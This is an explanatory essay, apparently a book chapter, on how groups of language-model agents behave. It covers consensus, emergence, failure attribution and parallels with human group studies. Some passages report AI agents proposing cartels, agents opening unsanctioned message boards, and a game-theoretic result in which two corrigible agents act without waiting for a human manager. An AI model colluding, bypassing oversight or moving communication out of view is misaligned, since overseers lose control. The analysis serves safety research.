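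### A good fit with the wrong cause

The equation with a bias term also shows why agreement is poor evidence that agents influence one another. With b = 1.5 and no bias, a group settles at m = 0.86 because its agents follow one another. A group with b = 0 and a bias of h = 1.29 also settles at 0.86, even though its agents ignore one another and respond only to the bias.

De Nobili (2026), in *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, found a real case of this kind. Agents on a square grid each saw whether their four neighbours said "yes" or "no" before choosing their own answer. De Nobili raised the sampling temperature and recorded how much the overall balance of answers fluctuated. In the standard model of a flat magnet, the peak in this fluctuation grows with a critical exponent of 1.75, so doubling the grid's side length makes the peak about 3.4 times as high.

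The exponent was 1.02 for Llama 3.1 8B, 2.01 for Mistral 7B and 1.75 for Phi-4-mini. The Phi-4-mini value matches that of a magnet, so groups of these agents seemed to behave like one. But De Nobili found that individual Phi-4-mini agents hardly responded to their neighbours. They agreed at low temperatures because they shared a preference for the same answer, and this preference weakened abruptly as the temperature rose. Over the small range of grid sizes tested, that weakening happened to produce the same exponent as a magnet.

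The preference may have been so strong because the answers were "yes" and "no", which had also caused trouble for De Marzo and colleagues. De Nobili swapped the two words in half of the runs, which cancels the preference in the averages but not within each run. The same models might influence one another more if the answers were neutral letters. The case still shows that finding the same exponent in two systems does not prove that it has the same cause in both.

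One way to tell whether agents influenced each other or already shared a preference is to start groups from different positions. *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?* (2026) proposes this for agents that hold opinions on a scale from 0 to 100. If groups that start with averages of 20 and 80 end near those values, the agents have probably averaged their opinions. If both groups end at 60, the model's built-in preference determined the result.

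De Marzo and colleagues' curve passes a test of this kind, because agents chose either letter depending on which had the majority. Apart from the swapped letters, only the list of opinions changed between an agent's decisions. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the majority influences agents, but the curve does not show how an agent makes its choice. An agent that read only three random entries on the list and adopted the majority opinion among them would produce a similar curve. If 60% of the group supported k, this agent would choose k 64.8% of the time, compared with 64.6% on the curve with b = 1.5. If 75% supported k, the figures would be 84% and 82%.

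The two accounts make the same predictions for small majorities but not for every change to the system. An agent that reads three entries would follow the majority just as strongly in a list of 1,000 as in a list of 50, whereas for most real models b falls as the list gets longer. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) argues that b falls because agents find it harder to detect a small majority in a long list. If so, the maximum group size depends on how well agents can read the list, and giving them a count of the opinions might remove the limit.

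De Marzo and colleagues have some evidence against this. They gave the models sequences of up to 501 letters, most of them almost evenly balanced, and asked which letter was more common. At the greatest length, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered correctly 80% of the time and GPT-4 Turbo 75%, although GPT-4 Turbo follows majorities far more strongly. Skill at counting therefore does not explain why some models have a higher b than others. But the sequences contained only letters, while the lists in the main experiment had a random name beside each opinion, which may make them harder to read. Giving the models the same lists but asking which opinion is more common, instead of which one they support, would separate their ability to identify the majority from their tendency to follow it.

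## How system-level and agent-level explanations fit together

There are two ways to explain why an agent in De Marzo and colleagues' experiment chose the letter k. A *system-level explanation* cites the design or state of the whole system, for example that most of the group already supported k. An *agent-level explanation* cites the agent's own model, instructions, beliefs or reasoning. For example, the agent may have read three entries on the list and copied the most common one. Both explanations can be true, but it is less obvious what the system-level one adds once the agent-level one is complete.

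### Weak and strong emergence

*Emergence* occurs when a group has a pattern or property that its members lack individually. For example, only a group can form a majority or share a convention. *Reconciling emergences* (Rosas, Mediano and colleagues, 2020) describes a weak and a strong version of the idea.

A popular definition by the philosopher Mark Bedau calls a pattern *weakly emergent* if it follows from what the parts do, but in a way so complicated that only a full simulation can reveal it. The name that a small group settles on in the naming game is probably an example. The size of the final majority in De Marzo and colleagues' experiment doesn't qualify, because it can be calculated from the equation m = tanh(bm) without simulating each step.

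A *strongly emergent* property would depend entirely on the parts but have effects that the parts could not account for, even in principle. Many scientists consider such properties impossible or ill-defined. AI systems give no reason to believe in them, because a computer calculates every output from the model's weights, its input text and some random numbers. Someone who had all of these could recompute what each agent did without mentioning the group.

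*Downward causation* means that a whole affects one of its own parts. Even a system of three bits can have a version of it, though the idea may sound as mysterious as strong emergence.

### Three bits and their parity

Rosas and colleagues' main example is a system of bits. Three bits have eight possible states, four with an even number of 1s (000, 011, 101 and 110) and four with an odd number (001, 010, 100 and 111). A state's *parity* is whether its number of 1s is even or odd. At each step, the system moves at random to one of the four states with the same parity as the current one.

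Suppose the current state is 011. The next state is equally likely to be 000, 011, 101 or 110. Each bit is 1 in two of these four states, so even someone who knows the whole current state can predict any single bit of the next one no better than chance. But the next state's parity is certain to be even. Knowing one or two bits of a state isn't enough to determine its parity. If the first two bits are 0 and 1, the parity still depends on the third.

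Rosas and colleagues measure this kind of pattern with *mutual information*, written I(A; B), which is how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Learning the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question is worth 1. If V is the parity now, V′ is the parity at the next step and X₁, X₂ and X₃ are the three bits now, the score is

Ψ = I(V; V′) − [I(X₁; V′) + I(X₂; V′) + I(X₃; V′)]

The current parity determines the next parity, so it gives 1 bit of information about it. Each of the system's bits alone gives none, so Ψ is 1. A positive Ψ means that the whole predicts its own future better than its parts do separately. If the system kept its parity only 90% of the time, Ψ would be about 0.53.

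If the three bits are always identical and never change, the system stays at either 000 or 111. Each bit then predicts the state of the whole perfectly, and Ψ is 1 − 3 = −2. This information is *redundant* because every part has all of it, whereas the parity is *synergistic* because it is available only from the parts together. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, propose to call a system's behaviour emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for the task. Perfectly synchronised parts cannot meet this standard, but agents that run on the same model can if they behave differently.

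A system with both kinds of information can score below zero despite being emergent, because the score subtracts redundant information once for every part that has it. Researchers also have to choose the group-level quantity in advance, as *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) points out. In the system that always keeps its parity, tracking only whether most of the bits were 1s would give a score of about 0.05 instead of 1.

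A small change to the rule produces downward causation. If the parity of all three bits sets the first bit at the next step, and coin tosses set the other two, then the three bits together predict the first bit's next value perfectly, although no single bit predicts it at all.

Neither system is strongly emergent in the mysterious sense. An observer who knows all three bits can work out the parity, so the whole has an advantage only over the parts taken separately. Rosas and colleagues write that their theory concerns predictive power, not "explicability". Something must also keep the parity constant, since three bits set by independent coin tosses would have a random parity. The score can detect this coordination, but finding the rule behind it takes further work.

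### A test on groups of language models

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) looked for this kind of coordination in groups of ten agents. As in Ilami and Heydari's guessing game, the agents' numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents did not see one another's guesses or know how many agents there were. They were told only whether the total was too high or too low. If all ten respond to "too high" in the same way, the total may swing back and forth past the target, so it helps if some agents adjust more than others.

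Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents with each of three prompts. The first contained only the rules of the game, the second also gave each agent a persona, and the third added both personas and an instruction to think about what other agents might do. Riedl compared the results with shuffled versions to rule out patterns that could arise by chance. The shuffling broke the link between an agent and its guesses or between the timing of different agents' guesses.

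Groups with all three prompts had more synergistic information than the shuffled data, but this evidence comes from pooling many groups. Only about 3.5% of groups passed the main test individually, fewer than the roughly 5% normally expected by chance. The test can therefore detect a tendency across hundreds of groups but cannot reliably identify one coordinated group.

Giving agents personas made the differences between them more stable, so that some consistently guessed lower than others. Sets of three agents reliably carried information about the group's next error only when the agents were also told to think about others. A designer can therefore change how agents' choices fit together by changing a prompt, even when the agents cannot communicate.

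It is less clear whether this coordination is useful. Success rates did not differ significantly between the three prompts. Groups did better when they had both synergy, which suggests complementary roles, and redundancy, which suggests a shared direction, but neither predicted success on its own. Riedl also estimated how much the instruction to think about others improved success by increasing synergy, but the estimate fell just short of statistical significance. The study used only one task, and the small Llama 3.1 8B model mostly failed at it. Riedl adds that synergy is not a sign of sophisticated thought, since much simpler systems have it too.

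### The exclusion argument

If a computer calculates everything from the states of individual agents, the state of the group seems to have no effect of its own. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim made an argument of this form about minds and brains, which List and Menzies set out and criticise in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*.

Suppose that five agents hold the opinions k, k, z, k and z. A sixth agent sees this list and chooses k. The argument that the majority did not cause its choice has four steps:

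1. The majority *supervenes* on the five opinions, which means that it cannot change unless at least one of them changes.
2. The five opinions, together with the sixth agent's own state, are enough to cause its choice.
3. If something is enough to cause an effect, nothing distinct that supervenes on it can also cause that effect. This is the *exclusion principle*.
4. The majority therefore did not cause the choice.

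The exclusion argument can't justify replacing system-level explanations with agent-level ones, because it undermines both. An agent's beliefs supervene on numbers inside a computer, and those numbers are enough to produce its output. By the same logic, the agent's beliefs, instructions and reasoning cause nothing either. Most critics avoid this result by rejecting the exclusion principle or changing what it covers.

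### Four replies, one example

One reply comes from Woodward's *Downward Causation Defended* (2021), which holds that X causes Y when a suitable manipulation of X changes Y, even if X is at a higher level than Y. If a researcher changes the list so that most agents support z, and the sixth agent then chooses z, the majority made a difference to that choice.

The researcher could not change the majority without also changing some individual opinions, because the majority consists of those opinions. One could object that the individual opinions may have caused the effect, since a good experiment holds other possible causes fixed. Woodward (2022), in *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems*, rejects the demand to hold them fixed because it cannot be met. This seems right, since the opinions are part of the majority rather than a separate cause. The extra computation that comes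 with adding a manager, by contrast, is a real confounder because a researcher can vary it separately.

List and Menzies add a way to decide which level the cause is on. Their example, from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, is a pigeon trained to peck only at red things. When it pecks at a crimson target, the crimson color is enough to make it peck, but a scarlet target would have had the same effect. The target's redness made the difference, because the pigeon pecks at the target if it is red and not otherwise.

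The list of five opinions works in the same way. There are 32 possible lists, and 16 of them have a majority for k. Suppose the sixth agent always follows the majority. It chooses k with those 16 lists and z with the other 16, so the majority makes the difference. The exact list k, k, z, k, z is too specific, because the agent would also have chosen k if the list had been k, z, k, k, z. In this case, the exclusion principle rules out the lower-level explanation, the exact list, as the cause in favor of the majority.

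The result depends on how the agent works. If it instead reads only the first three entries of the list k, k, z, z, z, it chooses k although the majority supports z. The majority among the first three entries, rather than the majority of the whole group, now makes the difference to its choice. Researchers can test for this by keeping the group majority the same and changing which agents hold which opinion. List and Menzies analyze only causes that always have the same effect, so for most real agents researchers would have to ask what makes a choice more likely.

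Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit give higher-level properties a more modest role in what they call *program explanation*. When boiling water cracks a sealed flask, particular molecules break the glass. The boiling still explains the crack, because it ensures that some molecules or other will hit the glass hard enough.

Suppose the sixth agent reads three entries at random. If three of the five agents support k, it will find a majority for k 70% of the time. If four of them do, any three entries will include at least two votes for k, so the agent will always choose k. On Jackson and Pettit's view, the three entries it reads cause the choice, but the four-to-one majority explains why other entries would have led to the same choice. A complete record of what the agent read would not include this explanation.

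Craver and Bechtel, in *Top-down causation without top-down causes*, prefer not to say that a whole causes changes in its parts. They divide such claims into causal relations, which hold only between things at the same level, and relations between a whole and what makes it up. The five agents post opinions, and the list carries them to the sixth agent, which chooses k. These are all causes at the level of agents and messages. The sixth agent's choice then becomes part of a larger majority, but it does not cause that majority the way one event causes a later one.

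The statement "consensus made the agents agree" explains nothing if "consensus" just means that they agree. It is informative if it means that agents who had already agreed influenced those who had not, and an investigator can then look for the messages that influenced them.

The four replies differ over the word "cause", but they lead to the same predictions about the sixth agent. In all four, system-level explanations can still identify what would have to change for the outcome to be different, which Kim's argument doesn't rule out.

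### Tight and loose constraints

A system-level explanation can leave out more about the agents when the system gives them fewer options. In 1972, the philosopher Spiro Latsis contrasted single-exit situations, like the sports stadium, with situations that have several reasonable exits. In a perfectly competitive market, a firm that charges more than the market price sells nothing, and one that sells below cost eventually goes bankrupt, so an economist can predict a firm's price without knowing how its managers think. When there are only a few firms, each must guess how the others will respond, so the managers' habits and beliefs matter more.

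The philosopher Debra Satz and the political scientist John Ferejohn similarly argued in 1994 that rational-choice theory explains behaviour best where constraints are tight, because the explanation then depends on the structure of the situation rather than on an accurate account of anyone's psychology. The theory should therefore work better for competing firms than for consumers, who can make poor choices for years without being forced out of the market.

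The AI markets fit this pattern. Gode and Sunder's random traders did well because the auction rules required little of them. Vending-Bench Arena had few sellers, and they could write to one another, so they could compete or collude. The rules of that market can explain why collusion was tempting, but not why Fable 5 proposed cartels and GPT-5.5 never did.

Swapping the model that agents run on is a practical way to measure how much a system constrains their behavior. If very different models behave the same way, the system explains most of their behavior. This conclusion holds only for the kinds of models tested, since a new model may take an action that the system allows but the others didn't take.

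### "Why this agent?" and "why some agent?"

The best level of explanation also depends on what one wants to explain. Suppose 1,000 agents can write to a shared folder, and each independently has a 0.5% chance of leaving a message for the others. The chance that at least one does is 99.3% (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰).

Some agent left a message because there were 1,000 agents, all of them could write to the folder, and each had more than a tiny chance of leaving one. Agent 417 in particular may have done so because its task was impossible, or because a random choice of words early in its reasoning led it to think about asking for help. These facts about agent 417 do little to explain why the folder contained a message at all, since the chance of a message would still have been 99.3% without that agent.

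The Hugging Face incident seems to have had this structure, because different agents started message boards independently. PHASEONE10841's impossible task helps explain why that agent asked for ideas, but not why there was a board.

Why some agent left a message can depend on the model as well as the system's design, since both affect each agent's 0.5% chance of leaving one. If another model had only a 0.001% chance under the same design, the chance of at least one message from 1,000 agents would be about 1%. A designer could therefore prevent most messages by closing the folder or changing the model, but not by finding and removing agent 417.

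### When corrigible agents form an incorrigible group

A property *composes* if a group has it whenever every member has it. Some safety properties may not compose, so testing each agent alone may not be enough to show that the group is safe. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proves that *corrigibility*, an agent's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off, does not compose.

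*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) models a single agent that can act immediately, wait for a human to approve or veto the action, or switch itself off. The agent has the same goal as the human but is unsure whether the action is good. Suppose the action is equally likely to gain 1 or lose 1. Acting immediately gains 0 on average, while waiting gains 0.5 if the human always decides correctly, because the human will veto the action when it is harmful. The agent's uncertainty therefore gives it a reason to wait.

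Agrawal and colleagues assume that the human sometimes makes mistakes. In their main examples, the human approves an action worth 1 about 73% of the time. The agent's belief about the value of its action follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. It prefers to wait, or is indifferent, when

|μ| ≤ σ² / 2β

where β measures how error-prone the human is. With σ and β both equal to 1, the agent is corrigible if μ is between −0.5 and 0.5. Above that range, it is so confident that it would rather act than risk a mistaken veto. Below it, the agent would rather switch itself off.

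In the two-agent example, each agent controls one advertising campaign for the same firm, and a human manager can stop either campaign unless an agent launches it without asking. If only one campaign runs, each agent expects it to be worth 0.48 if it is its own and −0.48 if it is the other agent's. If both campaigns run, they share a budget, and the result is 40% of the first campaign's value plus 60% of the second's. Each cell of the table gives the payoff agent 1 expects, then the payoff agent 2 expects.

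| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 acts | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 is off | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

Each agent is corrigible when the other is off, because its expected payoff is 0.49 from waiting and 0.48 from acting. But if both agents are on and waiting, agent 1 can raise its expected payoff from 0.39 to 0.41 by acting. Agent 2 can then raise its own from 0.03 to 0.10 by acting too. The only Nash equilibrium in which neither agent chooses at random is for both to launch their campaigns without asking, although each would have a higher expected payoff if both waited.

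Both agents' payoff is the firm's actual profit, so they share a goal, but they disagree about the campaigns. Each sees a risk that if it waits, the manager may approve only the other agent's campaign, and it can remove that risk by launching its own.

Agrawal and colleagues also show when corrigible agents do form a corrigible group. This depends on how much each agent's action would add, given what the others do. If the values of the actions simply add up, each agent contributes the same amount whether or not the others act, so the group is corrigible at any size.

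This condition fails when the agents share a budget. If agent 2 acts, agent 1's contribution is 0.4 times the difference between the two campaigns' values, which agent 1 expects to be 0.4 × 0.96 = 0.384. The variance of its estimate is 0.32, so it would prefer to wait only if it expected at most 0.16. Sharing the budget reduces agent 1's uncertainty much more than its expected gain, so the agent becomes too confident to wait.

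These agents were barely corrigible to begin with, since 0.48 is close to the limit of 0.5. If each had expected its own campaign to be worth 0.2 and the other's −0.2, agent 1 would have been willing to wait even when agent 2 acted. Agrawal and colleagues report that the failure also occurs with many other ways of combining payoffs, so it does not depend on this budget. But they have not tested it with language models, and their agents choose simultaneously, cannot communicate and know each other's beliefs.

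An earlier version of Agrawal and colleagues' paper has a different example, in which two countries' AI systems respond to a cyberattack. Each system gets 6 if both wait and 3 if both act. If only one acts, it gets 4 and the other gets 2. Both waiting and both acting are equilibria, so a promise to wait is believable, like a promise to hunt the stag. In the advertising example, agent 1 would gain by breaking the same promise, so the remedy has to change the payoffs or the options. If the software launched a campaign only after the manager approved it, the agents could not bypass the manager, whatever they believed.

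The two agents have the same beliefs and goals alone as together. An agent-level explanation of why they launched their campaigns is therefore accurate, but it has to mention the other agent and the shared budget. Testing each agent with the other switched off would miss both.

### When a group counts as an agent

Treating a whole group as one agent is sometimes useful. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a group qualifies if it has something like beliefs and goals and acts on them with reasonable consistency. Consistency is harder for a group to achieve than it may seem, because a group can be inconsistent even when each of its members is consistent.

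Suppose the retailer has three reviewers and sends an offer only to customers who have bought something recently and have not opted out. The reviewers disagree about one customer:

| | Recent purchase? | Still opted in? | Send the offer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewer 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Reviewer 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each reviewer is consistent, but the majority accepts both conditions and rejects the offer that follows from them. The retailer can avoid this inconsistency by having the reviewers vote only on the two conditions and letting a program draw the conclusion. The group will then send the offer, although two of its three members would not. Its decision still depends on what the members think, but an observer cannot predict it by asking whether most of them would send the offer.

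A group needs some procedure of this kind to act as an agent. Cursor's final coding system comes fairly close, because its planners and judge kept it working towards one goal. Replacing one worker would not have changed that goal. The July message board is a weaker case, because each user had its own task and Wijk and colleagues do not describe a settled way of deciding what the whole group believed or wanted.

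Treating a group as an agent is worthwhile if it improves predictions. Someone who saw the AI consultancy as one agent trying to finish a proposal would have expected it to carry on after a member objected, while someone looking only at that member might have expected the work to stop. To explain why the other members ignored the objection, one has to look beyond both views to their instructions and the rule for handling refusals.

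### Finding the agent and the step at fault

Engineers face these problems when a team of agents fails and they have only a long log to work from. *Failure attribution* is the task of finding the agent and step responsible. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the *mistake step* as the earliest step whose error ultimately causes the system to fail. Researchers score a method by how often it identifies the right step and how often it identifies the right agent. Identifying the agent is easier because one agent may take many steps.

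Most methods have a language model read the log, all at once or one step at a time. Long logs contain much irrelevant material, and an early error may have no visible effect until much later. *DeFA* (2026) tries to solve this by linking each step to the earlier steps it drew on and the later ones it affected.

Accuracy in identifying the agent and step that caused a failure varies greatly with the method and the test. The Who&When benchmark contains 184 failed runs, each labeled with one decisive error, according to *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026). *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that, in the part of the benchmark with hand-built agent systems, simply having a model screen the log identified the right agent in 53% of cases and the right step in 19%. More elaborate methods do better. In one comparison, *DeFA*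 found the exact step in up to 52.7% of cases, a clear improvement on earlier methods.

Scores are higher on a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro. On its text tasks, a method that goes through the log step by step found the exact step containing the error in 66% to 72% of cases, depending on the model, and *DeFA* did better. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark's creators produced its 12,326 failed runs by taking successful runs, inserting one error into each and keeping those that then failed. This gives more reliable labels than judging afterwards what went wrong, because the creators know which error they added.

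It also means that every failure in the benchmark has a single responsible step, in a system that had just completed the same task successfully. A high score is therefore good evidence that a method can find one agent's mistake, but not that it can recognise a faulty system design.

A design fault may cause a failure without any agent making a mistake at any step. In the advertising example, each agent made the best choice available given its beliefs and the other agent's choice, and the two choices together bypassed the manager. In the AI consultancy, no agent had the job of checking the final proposal against the ethical constraint. An investigator can identify when the check should have happened, but no agent failed to do its job at that point.

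In other cases, attributing a failure to a single step is possible but misleading. Suppose the retailer's software makes the manager send each worker only its own part of a request, and as a result the worker that sends emails contacts someone who has opted out. The manager's message is the earliest step that could be at fault, so a method may attribute the failure to the manager. But the fault was in the software before the first logged step, and another agent using the same template would have sent the same message.

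The method could also attribute the failure to the worker, which could have checked the customer's record. Correcting either step would have prevented the email, so the attribution depends on the definition's rule of choosing the earliest error. The MAST taxonomy includes a category for system design, so it doesn't have to attribute every failure to one agent.

To find a design fault, engineers need to compare runs as well as read one closely. If the retailer repeats the same request 100 times and opted-out customers receive emails in 45 runs, the manager may seem to be at fault in some of those runs and the worker in others. The retailer can then add the opt-out rule to the template, keep the model the same and run the request another 100 times. If only 5 runs fail, the template was responsible for most of the earlier failures, whichever agent seemed to be at fault in the logs.

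## The comparison with human groups and institutions

Psychologists have long argued over whether people's behaviour comes mainly from their character or their situation. The dispute began in earnest in 1968, when Walter Mischel reviewed studies comparing people's scores on personality tests with their behaviour. The correlation was rarely above 0.3, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. At 0.3, a test accounts for only 9% (0.3²) of the variation in behaviour.

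Some psychologists concluded that situations must explain the variation in behavior that personality does not, but that variation also includes chance, measurement error and interactions between person and situation. In 1983, David Funder and Daniel Ozer converted the results of several famous experiments on situations to correlations and got about 0.4, only slightly higher than the correlations for personality. Personality also predicts average behavior over many occasions better than it predicts any single act.

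Mischel later distinguished strong situations from weak ones. In a strong situation, such as a red traffic light, nearly everyone understands what is going on and has the same reason to respond the same way. A weak situation, such as a party, leaves more to the individual, so personality matters more. For an AI agent, the model and any memories the agent has built up take the place of personality.

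### Obedience in Milgram's experiments

The best-known evidence for the power of situations comes from experiments that Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale, ran in 1961 and 1962. An experimenter asked each participant to act as a teacher and give a "learner" a stronger electric shock for each wrong answer, up to 450 volts. The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake. In the standard version, 25 of 40 participants continued to 450 volts.

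Milgram ran 23 versions of his experiment. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined the 21 in which obedience meant going to 450 volts, and found that 43.6% of the 740 participants obeyed. The table gives some of the paper's counts.

| Setting | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Someone else gives the shocks while the participant reads out the questions | 37 of 40 |
| Two fellow teachers urge the participant to obey | 29 of 40 |
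| Standard version, with the learner protesting from another room | 25 of 40 |
| The participant holds the learner's hand to the shock plate | 12 of 40 |
| The experimenter leaves and can be reached only by phone | 9 of 40 |
| Two fellow teachers refuse to continue | 4 of 40 |
| The participant chooses the level of the shocks | 1 of 40 |

The setting made a large difference, but participants in the same setting still behaved differently. Based on the counts for all 21 versions, the setting accounts for about 23% of the variation in who went to 450 volts. The other 77% is variation among people in the same setting, including chance. As with models and scaffolds, the split depends on which settings the researcher chose.

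According to *Identifying Systematic Disobedience in Milgram's Obedience Experiments*, participants who refused to continue were most likely to stop at 150 volts, when the learner first asked to be released. The learner's growing expressions of pain had no such effect. Participants therefore seem to have responded to what the request meant, and not just to how unpleasant the situation was.

### Why the participants obeyed

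Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher (2012), in *Contesting the “Nature” Of Conformity*, argue that Milgram's participants continued because they identified with the experimenter's scientific purpose. They point out that participants tended to comply when the experimenter said that the experiment required it, but typically refused when he said they had no choice. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the experimenter used these phrases in a fixed sequence, so only people who had already resisted several times were told they had no choice.

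Other evidence for this reading is also mixed. *Shock Treatment* describes a study in which present-day observers read about the versions of Milgram's experiment and estimated how far each would make them identify with the experimenter. Milgram's participants had obeyed more in the versions with higher estimates, but Milgram never measured identification. *Engaged followership and toxic science* (Birney, Reicher and colleagues, 2022) reports studies using an online task modelled on Milgram's. In two studies, participants followed harmful instructions for longer when the researchers presented the work as neuroscience instead of social science, but a third study did not replicate this.

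Haslam and Reicher also cite the drop in obedience, from 26 of 40 participants to 19 of 40, when Milgram moved his experiment from Yale to a commercial office. But Haslam and colleagues found no significant effect of location after adjusting for other factors. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* lists rival explanations, such as a reluctance to defy authority openly and a tendency to continue what one has begun.

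Identification is therefore a plausible but unproven explanation. Which explanation is correct matters in practice, because people who believe in a harmful project need a different remedy from people who are afraid to contradict the person in charge.

### The Stanford prison experiment

In 1971, the psychologist Philip Zimbardo randomly assigned students to be guards or prisoners in a mock prison at Stanford. The guards became so abusive that Zimbardo ended the experiment after six days. He concluded that their brutality was a natural consequence of the role.

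But the guards were given instructions as well as a role. Haslam and Reicher report that Zimbardo told them at their orientation that they could create "a sense of fear to some degree" in the prisoners. *Manufacturing Pessimism* describes archival evidence of explicit coaching, including on details such as blindfolds and strip searches. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of the role from that of the instructions, just as a test of a complete scaffold cannot separate the effect of its architecture from that of its prompts. Also, not every guard acted brutally, although all of them had the same role.

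Haslam and Reicher later ran their own mock prison, the BBC Prison Study, without taking a leadership role in it. Participants did not automatically conform to their assigned roles. The prisoners came to identify as a group, successfully challenged the guards and set up a more equal system. Some participants then grew dissatisfied with it and planned a much harsher hierarchy. This single case is enough to refute the claim that the roles alone always produce tyranny.

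A situation can change how often people do something without determining which people will do it. In Milgram's obedience experiments, 25 of 40 participants continued to 450 volts. When two fellow teachers refused to continue, 4 of 40 still went that far.

This lesson needs some adjustment for AI agents. If 40 copies of one model receive the same prompt and four of them break a rule, the four may have done so only because of chance or what they had read earlier. In that case, replacing them with fresh copies would not change the rate of rule-breaking. Replacing four people might lower it, because people have lasting differences in character.

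### Divided information and diffused responsibility

Research on organisations has found several ways that well-meaning people can fail as a team. In 1985, Garold Stasser and William Titus found that groups often chose the wrong candidate for a position because they mostly discussed facts that everyone already knew. Anthropic used the same design to test groups of four agents choosing between job candidates, and with most models the groups usually failed too.

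Another cause of failure is diffusion of responsibility, in which each person feels less obliged to act because others could. In a 1968 experiment by John Darley and Bibb Latané, participants heard someone apparently having a seizure over an intercom. Of those who thought they were the only listener, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening.

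Shen and colleagues suggested that responsibility may diffuse among AI agents in a similar way to how it does among people. But an agent may also keep quiet about a harmful plan because it never received the relevant facts, or because it takes its instructions to cover only its own part of the work. To test for diffusion, researchers could give every agent the same facts and instructions and vary only how many other agents it believes have seen them. If objections become rarer as that number rises, and more common again when one agent is explicitly told to object, the mechanism is probably the same as in people.

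A similar test would work for divided information. Researchers could tell each agent which facts only it knows. If groups then choose correctly, they had failed before because the agents did not realise that the others lacked their information. If groups still fail, the agents may be deferring to the apparent majority.

In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) describes agents that reached a familiar outcome, agreement on a name, through negotiation that was hidden by the fixed order in which they saw the options. Groups on five models played a naming game like the one that Flint Ashery and colleagues used. When all the agents saw the ten names in the same order, they agreed from the first interaction, so they seemed to be retrieving a convention without negotiating. When each agent saw the names in its own random order,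 the groups still settled on the same name because the agents shared a preference for it, but they needed 75 to 129 interactions instead of 50.

Bin Tareaf also tested whether groups of agents change over time as human groups do. In a public-goods game, agents on eight of 11 models matched people's contributions in the first round, but none did in the final round. People usually contribute less as the game goes on, while agents on seven of the models contributed more.

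In human experiments, contributions rise when players can pay to punish one another, but this option lowered final contributions in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison. Contributions fell furthest with the models that spent most on punishment. All the models were small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, so stronger ones may respond differently. Still, a designer can't assume that an institution will affect agents as it affects people, even when the agents use it readily.

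### What changes when the members are copies

In a group of people, diffusion of responsibility lowers each person's chance of helping more than it lowers the chance that someone helps. If five bystanders each have a 31% chance of helping, independently of the others, at least one will help 84% of the time (1 − 0.69⁵), about as often as a single bystander who feels fully responsible. But if the five are copies of one agent and always make the same choice, the chance that anyone helps remains 31%.

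*Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) compares human discussions of a logic puzzle with versions in which language models replace the participants and are anchored to their beliefs. The model groups ended with identical answers more often than the human groups did, and when nearly all the models agreed, they were usually wrong. Agreement in such a group is therefore weaker evidence of a correct answer than agreement among people who reached their views separately.

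Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj (2026) made a more detailed comparison in *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination*. They used a guessing game like Riedl's, in which the players' numbers must add up to a hidden target. In half of the games, players learned the exact error after each round instead of only its direction. They ran groups of 2 to 17 agents and matched the group sizes and targets to those of an earlier experiment with people.

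The table shows the average number of rounds that groups needed to solve the game, for people and for two of the models when told to reason step by step. Unsolved games ended after 15 rounds and count as 15.

| | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 players, exact error | 4.3 | 5.0 | 9.0 |
| 2–3 players, direction only | 9.3 | 6.7 | 8.1 |
| 10–17 players, exact error | 11.1 | 12.0 | 15.0 |
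| 10–17 players, direction only | 12.9 | 12.6 | 14.6 |

In small groups that learned only the direction of the error, DeepSeek and Gemini both needed fewer rounds than human groups. Knowing the exact error cut the human groups' time by more than half, but it helped DeepSeek much less and made Gemini slower.

The agents overreacted to this information. When a group's total was 20 too high, human groups lowered it by about 15 on average, while groups of agents lowered it by about 28, which left their total about 8 too low. In the extreme case, if ten agents each subtract the full 20, the total falls by 200.

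Some people solved this problem by keeping the same guess for a whole game, which left fewer people to coordinate. In the largest groups, 19% of players did this when they knew the exact error, but no agent ever did. Human groups also tended to improve from one game to the next, while most groups of agents did not, even though each agent had a record of its earlier guesses and the feedback.

Agents running the same model sometimes made identical guesses, but combining different models did not help. Variety helps in this game only if the players' responses complement each other, for example when some players change their guesses and others keep theirs. Instructions to develop consistent roles had no systematic effect either.

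Training changed this behaviour. Maini and colleagues rewarded a small Qwen model for keeping its guess when it could give a sensible reason. The chance that it kept its guess rose from near zero to near 100%, and groups often did best partway through training. The differences between people and agents in this game are therefore not permanent, and all the models tested are now old.

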